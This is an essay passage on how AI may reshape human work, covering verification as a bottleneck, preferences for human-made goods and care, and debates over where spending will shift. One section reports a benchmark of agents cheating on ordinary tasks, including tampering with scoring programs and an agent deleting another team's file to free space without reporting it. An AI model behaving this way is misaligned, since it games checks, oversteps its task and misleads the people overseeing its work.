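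### Steering the code at Google DeepMind

Software development provides a larger sample of people and AI working together. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company had not seen its own AI progress speed up significantly.

The 88% includes both one-sentence instructions and afternoons of rewriting, since both count as steering or contributing, though their value to the company could be very different. The percentage also depends on how the company has chosen to work. If engineers have to look at every change before it goes in, some of them will comment, and that raises the percentage. The figure therefore doesn't show that people are essential to 88% of the work.

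The other 12% matters too, because if one change in eight already goes through without such help, an engineer who used to steer eight changes a day now steers seven. Schillings (2026), in *Research to Reality with Google DeepMind*, describes the job as moving from writing code towards specifying, verifying and designing systems. Schillings is a vice president of research at the company, so this is how at least one manager there expects people to remain useful.

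A month after the October report, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed by AI's contribution to its own development. In The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he calls recursive self-improvement, by which he means AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. This is compatible with the 88%, because AI can greatly speed up a project that people still direct.

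Some researchers would like to keep that arrangement even if AI could manage alone. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, argue that companies should build AI specifically to do research with people, from the first idea to the experiment. They think this would be safer and more realistic than building AI that improves itself without people, which they consider dangerous and which may take a long time to achieve. Their argument implies judging a person's contribution by safety as well as speed. A person who slows a project down by a week has a negative marginal contribution if the firm measures only speed, but possibly a very large positive one if safety counts too and she notices that the new model is unsafe.

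### Is checking the job that remains?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that if AI can do the work and people must make sure it's right, checking could become the scarce and well-paid part. In its account, the cost of having an AI do a piece of work falls as compute gets cheaper, but the cost of having a person verify it can't fall as fast because verification takes human time and experience. The gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens.

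Suppose an AI writes a contract for $5, and a lawyer who charges $100 an hour needs an hour to check it. The checked contract costs $105, and would still cost $100 if the AI were free. A thousand copies of the AI could write thousands of contracts a day, but the lawyer could still check only eight. Because of bottleneck work like hers, Catalini and colleagues reject Restrepo's conclusion that losing human workers would barely affect the economy. Even if AI did 99% of the work, they argue, the remaining 1%, human oversight, would hold back growth.

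They divide work into four zones. The examples in the last column are only illustrations.

| Zone | Can AI do it cheaply? | Can people afford to check it? | For example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | A short program with good tests |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | A ten-year investment plan |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Repairing an old staircase |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Restoring trust in a divided team |

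The danger in the second row is that a firm may use the AI's work without checking it. Suppose 5% of the contracts contain a mistake that would cost the firm $1,000. Checking a contract costs $100 and saves the firm $50 on average, so the firm skips the check. But if each mistake also costs the client $3,000, a check would save the firm and the client $200 between them on average, which is more than the check costs. The need for checking creates a job only if somebody has a reason to pay for it, and making the firm legally responsible for the client's loss would give the firm that reason.

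The supply of checkers could shrink as well. Lawyers learn to spot a bad clause partly by drafting contracts as juniors. If firms give that work to AI, they train fewer of the people who could later check it, a problem Catalini and colleagues call the "missing junior loop". They cite research from 2019 in which surgical robots left trainee surgeons with less practice, so some had to learn the skills unofficially. Today's experienced lawyers could earn more as a result, since they would face fewer competitors in ten years' time, but people just leaving law school would find it harder to get the training they need.

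### Machines that check machines

The argument depends on verification needing a person, which is mostly no longer true for mathematical proofs. The proof-checking software Lean accepted Physical Superintelligence's proof, so nobody had to read all of it to know that it was correct. A person still has to confirm that the theorem written in Lean is the one people care about, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. But reading a statement of a few lines is much faster than reading a proof of several hundred pages.

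Most work has no equivalent of Lean. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* discusses this problem in science, where AI agents can now produce ideas faster than scientists can validate them. The essay describes a researcher whose team would have saved years if he'd had an AI's insight earlier. He would still have had to test it, which can take months however good the hypothesis is. Testing is partly physical work, so people keep it only as long as they are better or cheaper than robots in the laboratory.

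Another option is to have one AI review another's work. Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence, because the worker and the reviewer share blind spots. The tie-breaking example shows they are right about two copies of the same model, but their objection is weaker when the reviewer comes from a different company or can run tests. Human reviewers have blind spots too. In the physics test, an AI caught mistakes that the experts had missed.

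A firm can also check a sample. If a lawyer checks 300 randomly chosen contracts and finds no mistakes, the firm can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all its contracts contain one. This holds whether the AI has written ten thousand contracts or ten million, so the checking doesn't have to grow with the amount of work. But sampling doesn't fix the bad contracts nobody checked, and it's a poor defence against rare mistakes that are so expensive the firm can't accept even one.

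Checking an AI's work is hardest when the AI has made it look successful. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, across 25 scenarios and 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the worst model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%.

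Cheating here includes tampering with the program that scores the work, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, the user asked an agent to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. Someone who checked only the amount of free space would have thought the task had been done properly.

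These results support Catalini and colleagues, since a score alone can't tell a firm whether an agent did what it was supposed to. But they also suggest that firms can reduce the need for human checkers by choosing a better model. If it costs $10 to check a run and the checker always notices cheating, the firm pays about $16 for each case she finds with the worst model and $1,250 with the best, because she has to read 125 of the best model's runs on average to find one.

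She is therefore worth employing to check the best model only if cheating does a lot of damage, or if she also finds ordinary mistakes. The exact rates are uncertain. Faisal estimates 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%, which is still far below the rates for the worst models.

Checking will probably remain human work longest where errors do serious damage, tests are slow and nobody can specify a good result in advance. This work could employ many people, but that doesn't mean human checking will limit the whole economy. Some of the work will disappear whenever somebody invents a better test.

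### Will there always be something to add?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, is among the best-known defenders of a lasting human role. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, accepts that AI could be as transformative as the industrial revolution. But he compares it with electricity, which people had to turn into useful products and then fit into their work. Building a capable AI in the laboratory is only the start of that process, so he thinks no milestone a company could reach in the lab would suddenly put everyone out of work.

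He expects jobs to change radically, and he wants people to start building skills that complement AI, along with judgement and taste. He warns that someone who believes AI will soon replace everyone may concentrate on making money before her skills become worthless. If AI instead amplifies what people can do, she'll have missed perhaps the best time in history to learn.

A person could also make the opposite mistake, and spend five years on a skill that complements the AI of 2026 only to find that the AI of 2031 has it. Narayanan's advice therefore depends on his prediction that AI will mainly amplify people. He says his framework holds unless there is some break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement. Kavukcuoglu's remarks suggest that at least a mild form of recursive self-improvement has begun.

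The strongest reply is that people teach AI the skills that are supposed to complement it. Catalini and colleagues point out that AI agents are acquiring the judgement that economists' models usually reserve for people. They call one part of this the "codifier's curse", in which experts turn what they know into data that trains their replacements. Each expert may still be acting rationally, because a firm will pay well for the knowledge and would buy it from a colleague if she refused.

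The same thing could happen to the woman who knew the answer to a tenth of the questions. Each time she overrules the AI, the firm can record the case and her reasons. If the AI learns to answer half of those questions as reliably as she does, its accuracy without her rises from 95% to 95.25%, and what she adds falls from half a percentage point to a quarter. Once it learns the rest, it reaches 95.5% without her.

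Narayanan's argument about slow adoption is a good reason to expect a person's contribution to shrink slowly, but it doesn't show that the shrinking will stop. In chess, the contribution took nearly two decades to disappear. It would take longer in a job where the useful information keeps changing, because the person would be learning new things while the AI was learning the old ones. A nurse who talks to her patients every morning, for example, learns something new about them each day. An AI could talk to them too, and her advantage would then depend on whether they told her things they wouldn't tell it.

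## Which work stays human because a human does it?

Some patients would rather hear bad news from a nurse they know, even if an AI could explain it better. For them the nurse is part of the service, so scoring only the explanation leaves out some of what she provides. People could keep work like this even if AI beat them at every task on a list. There are four kinds of such work, and each needs a person for a different reason.

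| Work | Why it needs a person | What could change that |
|---|---|---|
| Care, live performance, handmade goods | Taste: customers want a person | Customers get used to machines |
| Contests among people | Logic: a machine can't win a race for people. Taste: spectators care who wins | Spectators lose interest |
| Serving as a juror, voter or accountable official | Mostly law | New laws |
| Saying what you want | Logic: nobody else's wishes are yours | You let an AI choose for you |

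The winner of the women's 800 metres will be a person by definition, but that doesn't guarantee anyone will pay to watch. Chess is encouraging, because it has kept its audience for decades after computers overtook the champions. But contests support few people, since a tournament with 1,000 players may award money to only the best ten.

The law requires jurors to be human, but a parliament could vote to let an AI serve. A patient's consent has to come from her more by definition than by law. An AI might predict with 99% accuracy whether she will agree to an operation, but its prediction isn't her agreement. She could still authorise the AI to agree for her, and her authorisation would then be the only human act left.

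The economist Philip Trammell told Patel that rules reserving such roles for people are "transitional". Political systems have changed many times since people lived in small bands, and he expects efficient AI-run systems to outcompete the rest. History shows that the rules can change, but this is weak evidence that voters would give up their own vote, since many of the big changes gave more people a say.

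Responsibility can also keep a person in a job without leaving her much to do. If an official had to sign 10,000 AI decisions in an eight-hour day, she would have less than three seconds for each. She would be legally responsible for them, but she could hardly be exercising judgement.

Only you can say whether you would rather spend a week by the sea or in the mountains, but hardly anyone is paid to have preferences. Designers, editors and shop buyers are paid to predict what other people want, and a machine could in principle do that better than they do.

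*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared human designers with an AI in a small market for computer games with 1,025 participants. The human designers improved a plain game by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent, and could play the game between rounds. The competing AI sent the same agent a single message and never tried the result. Players then said how much they would pay to play the new game for at least a minute instead of the plain one, knowing that they might have to pay. They offered 47 cents on average for the AI's games and 37 cents for those of amateur designers. Game developers and other creative professionals had expected to beat the AI by 17 cents. They made better games than the amateurs, but players still valued their games less than the AI's.

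### What people say and what they pay

Many people say they prefer human work. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* describes 16 experiments with 27,000 people. Readers rated writing 6.2% lower on average when they learned that AI was involved. The researchers tried presenting the AI as more human or as a collaborator, but neither reliably raised the ratings. They collected the data between March 2023 and June 2024, so attitudes may have changed since.

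Labels can reverse a judgement. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked 556 people which of two passages better matched a given literary style. One was a translated passage by the French writer Raymond Queneau, and the other was by GPT-4.

| Labels | Share choosing the AI's passage |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% |

Swapping the labels thus moved 13.7% of people's choices and 34.3% of the choices 13 AI models made about the same passages. AI agents that shop for people might therefore favour human-made goods more than those people do.

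The effect isn't always there. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, showed 254 people a short AI-written story and found no reliable difference in ratings between those who thought a person had written it and those who thought an AI had. The sample was too small to rule out a modest penalty for supposed AI authorship. The first group typically guessed that the story had taken 148 minutes to write, while the second typically guessed six minutes. People who guessed a longer time tended to enjoy the story more.

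The style of written advice may matter as much as the label naming its author. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, gave 285 people the same financial facts and recommendations in different styles. Text in the style of an AI assistant scored about half a standard deviation higher for quality when it was labeled as a certified financial planner's than when it had no label. But people preferred the planner's style even without labels. Planners who rely on their style therefore have little protection from AI, which can copy it.

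The preference for a person looks strongest in emotional support. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, by Rubin, Li and colleagues, found across nine studies with 6,282 people that participants valued AI-written replies more if they thought a human had sent them. Some would even wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get one immediately from a chatbot, according to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*. They valued a reply less if they suspected that the human had used AI. In the four studies of *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, participants thought the AI's replies were better but still chose to hear from a person.

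Wages depend mainly on whether people will pay more for human work, and the evidence on that is less encouraging. For *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had 654 people read the opening of a story by GPT-4. Those who knew that an AI had written it rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower than those who thought it was by an acclaimed author. But the two groups' offers for the rest of the story differed by only a fifth of a cent. Over a third of the participants said they would pay more for human writing, but even their offers were almost the same whether they thought the author was an AI or a human.

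Labeling games as human-made or AI-made made no clear difference to what players would pay either. Across Conlon and Schwardmann's studies, players offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the human-made ones when they didn't know who had designed them, and 6.0 cents more when they did. Telling players that the human designer would receive their money didn't help the human-made games.

These were cheap products that people used for a few minutes. Someone who doesn't care who designed a one-minute game may care a great deal who looks after her father. Buyers also seem to pay for human origin when an object is one of a kind. *What will be scarce?*, by the economist Alex Imas, describes an experiment in which people bid for art prints. They valued a human-made print 44% more if only one copy existed, but an AI-made print just 21% more. So I expect a painter to keep more of her income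 than someone who writes product descriptions.

Buyers also have to know what they are getting. Players in the games market put the chance that a person had designed a game at 59% when an AI had designed it and 58% when a person had. In an online test with 11,123 people, *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, 2026) found that people were 22 percentage points more likely to think a picture was human-made if they had picked it as their favourite.

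Dishonest sellers can exploit buyers' willingness to pay more for human-made work. Suppose buyers would pay $50 for a human-made picture and $5 for an AI-made one, but half the pictures sold as human-made are fakes. A buyer who knows this will offer $27.50. A painter who needs $40 a picture then has to stop selling, which leaves an even larger share of fakes. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) treats proof of human origin as something workers depend on. A live concert or a nurse's visit doesn't need such proof because people can see who is doing the work, at least until robots can pass for people.

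### How tastes and laws could change

Some people have formed emotional bonds with chatbots such as Replika and Character.ai. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* calls this a significant challenge to the view that human company can't be replaced, but distinguishes chatbot companionship from professional care. On this account, a companion chatbot provides company where no person was available, while a therapist's client also pays for someone who has chosen to be there and is accountable for her work. The two can still compete, because a teenager who confides in a chatbot may never go to the counsellor he would otherwise have seen.

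Imas suggested to Patel that evolution might preserve the preference for people, because someone who likes human company is more likely to find a partner and have children. Patel replied that this depends on how people reproduce in the future. Even if Imas is right, natural selection takes many generations, but a therapist's clients could leave within a few years.

A state can gradually loosen a law that reserves work for people. Suppose it lets an AI prescribe acne creams if a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and afterwards checks only a weekly sample. If the service reaches 10,000 patients, a doctor will have approved prescriptions in advance for 1% of them. Every other medicine would still need a human prescriber.

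### When no amount of compute will do

In Restrepo's model, wages have a limit even for people whose customers prefer a human. Restrepo argues that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked that touch. Most parents surely wouldn't, because they are paying for the child to recover. But someone who hires a friend's string quartet for a wedding wants the friend to play, and a machine can't provide that.

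The limit depends on how much compute it takes to replace an hour of someone's work. Suppose running a copy of the AI costs $1 an hour.

| Copy-hours needed to replace one hour of her work | Most an employer would pay her for the hour |
|---|---|
| 1/20 | 5 cents |
| 100 | $100 |
| 10,000 | $10,000 |
| No amount is enough | No limit set by compute |

In the last row, Restrepo's cap no longer applies, because his proof assumes the amount of compute is always finite. If people wanted ever more of her work as they got richer, it would be bottleneck work, and her wage could keep rising with the economy. If they soon had enough of it, her wage would level off.

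Her customers can also do something else with their time. Suppose an evening at her concert is worth $60 to a music lover, and a free AI show at home is worth $50. He would pay at most $10 for a ticket. If the AI show improves until it is worth $70 to him, he won't come even if she lets him in free. She can therefore lose her audience to AI even though an AI, by definition, can't give a human concert.

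Trammell makes this argument in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), noting that rich people who prefer driverless taxis wouldn't go back to human drivers even if the ride were free. The argument is strongest for entertainment, because people have limited time in an evening. It is weaker for a patient who wants somebody to hold her hand during an operation, because she isn't giving up much else.

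### Will spending move towards people?

Imas expects it will. In 1900 about 40% of American workers were farmers, and fewer than 2% are now. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent the rest of their money on other things. He expects cheap AI-made goods to have the same effect, with the money going to what he calls the "relational sector", where the person is part of the value. He cites research that attributes more than three quarters of such shifts to rising incomes rather than changing prices. The richest fifth of American households now spend 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the ratio is much larger for restaurants, entertainment and education.

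Even a weak taste for human services could in theory lead people to spend nearly all their money on them. Trammell shows this with a formula for a consumer's satisfaction:

10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Let K be the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can give a consumer at most 10 points of satisfaction, and human services at most one, however much she has of either. The supply of human services stays fixed, say at L = 1, while machines keep making more goods. Prices are proportional to the satisfaction from one extra unit, so spending on machine-made goods is proportional to 10K × e^(−K) and spending on human services to L × e^(−L).

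| Quantity of machine-made goods | Share of spending on human services |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

By the last row, she has so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing to her, while an extra hour with a human musician is worth as much as before.

Trammell doesn't expect spending to shift towards work that people value because a human does it, since people keep inventing new things to buy. He imagines a Mongolian economist centuries ago who predicts that everyone will soon have enough horses, yogurt and tents, and will spend the rest of their money on singers. People did become vastly richer, but they bought cars, telephones and holidays, and the share they spend on singers is still negligible. In the United States, arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of the economy, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6%.

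Optimists can also point to history. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* gives the example of the player piano, which plays itself. Restaurants and hotels have been able to replace their pianists with player pianos for more than a century, yet some still pay a person to play. This shows that a human job can survive automation, but not that it will employ many people.

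Imas and Trammell disagree less than it seems. Imas accepts that the labour share may fall, and claims only that human services will remain a substantial part of the economy. Trammell is writing about the very long run. He objects when Imas uses the spending of today's rich to predict what everyone will buy later, because today's rich can't yet buy what AI will invent. I think he is right, and I think the labour share is more likely to fall than to hold steady. But pay can rise while labour's share of income falls.

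### How many jobs, and who pays for them?

Suppose a country's income grows from 100 to 1,000, after adjusting for prices, while the share that people spend on human services falls from 20% to 5%. If all this money goes to wages, the service workers' total pay rises from 20 to 50. It would fall below its starting level only if the share dropped below 2%.

That is good news for people who already do this work, but many other workers may soon join them. Suppose 60 workers each earned one unit at the start, their wages made up 60% of national income, and 20 of them worked in human services. If AI takes over everything else and the other 40 move into human services, all 60 now share the 50 units spent there. Each earns 0.83, or 17% less than before, although the country is ten times richer. Spending 6% of income on human services instead of 5% would restore the old wage.

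Imas counts nearly 50 million American jobs in fields such as education, care and hospitality. But much of the work in these jobs doesn't have to be done by a person. A doctor who comforts patients also fills in insurance forms, for example. If customers insist on a person for only a fifth of the hours, that would leave the equivalent of about 10 million full-time jobs at today's level of demand. The number would be higher if people bought more of these services as they got richer.

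People could buy far more hours of human work in some services than in others. If 100 people each give and receive 30 hours a week of tutoring, massage or conversation, all 100 have a job. A singer who fills a 20,000-seat arena for two hours takes up 40,000 hours of her audience's time and only two of her own. So if human services ever employ most people, most of those jobs will probably involve serving one or a few customers at a time.

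Most of the money spent on human services would have to come from people who own machines. Patel points out that money leaves the human economy, because workers in human services also buy machine-made goods, while the machines' supply chains may employ nobody. In the example, if everyone spends 5% of their income on human services, the workers pay only 2.5 of the 50 units, and the owners pay the other 47.5 out of their income of 950.

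Everybody could be a customer if everybody owned a share of the machines, but if a few families owned nearly all of them, many of the new jobs might resemble domestic service. Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* describes the relational sector as a return to a much older idea of labour, in which people get work through whom they know. That would disadvantage people who do their job well but struggle to make friends.

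Carers may not receive the extra money either. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* points out that women, migrants and people on low incomes do a disproportionate share of care work. If a family pays an agency $60 an hour for a human carer and the agency pays her $20, the agency keeps most of the money. Imas also warns that his argument works best for rich countries, and that countries that depend on exporting standard goods have more to fear.

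### Being useful and being needed

Work has given people the sense that others depend on them. Restrepo ends his paper by describing the loss of that sense, which wages don't measure. If half of today's workers stopped, the economy would collapse, but he writes that in the economy he describes, "we would not be missed."

In *Automation, work and the achievement gap* (2021), the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm also worry that automation threatens achievement, which they think is a large part of what makes work meaningful. In their view, a good result is an achievement only if it comes from the person's own effort and skill. If a mathematician types one sentence and an AI finds the proof, she has achieved very little, even though the theorem has been proved.

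People already value doing things that others could do better. An amateur runner who finishes a marathon in four hours is proud of it, even though the winner took about half that time and a car would have been faster still. The human designers in the games market partly support this. Nearly nine in ten at least moderately enjoyed the work, and most would have paid for the chance to do it. After they watched an AI design a game, their pride in their own games fell slightly, by 0.14 standard deviations, but Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant change in their enjoyment.

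The reply works well for people who want to do something difficult. It works less well for someone who wants to be useful, such as a hospital porter who likes his job because patients depend on him. He can take up running, but nobody will depend on him to do it.

Parents are a better example for him. A mother who reads to her son doesn't need to read better than a professional actor or an AI. Her son wants her to do it, and he would miss her if she stopped, whatever the effect on national income. Friends and neighbours can need each other in the same way. But people don't get to choose who needs them, and somebody without close family or friends may have relied more than anyone else on a job to be needed.
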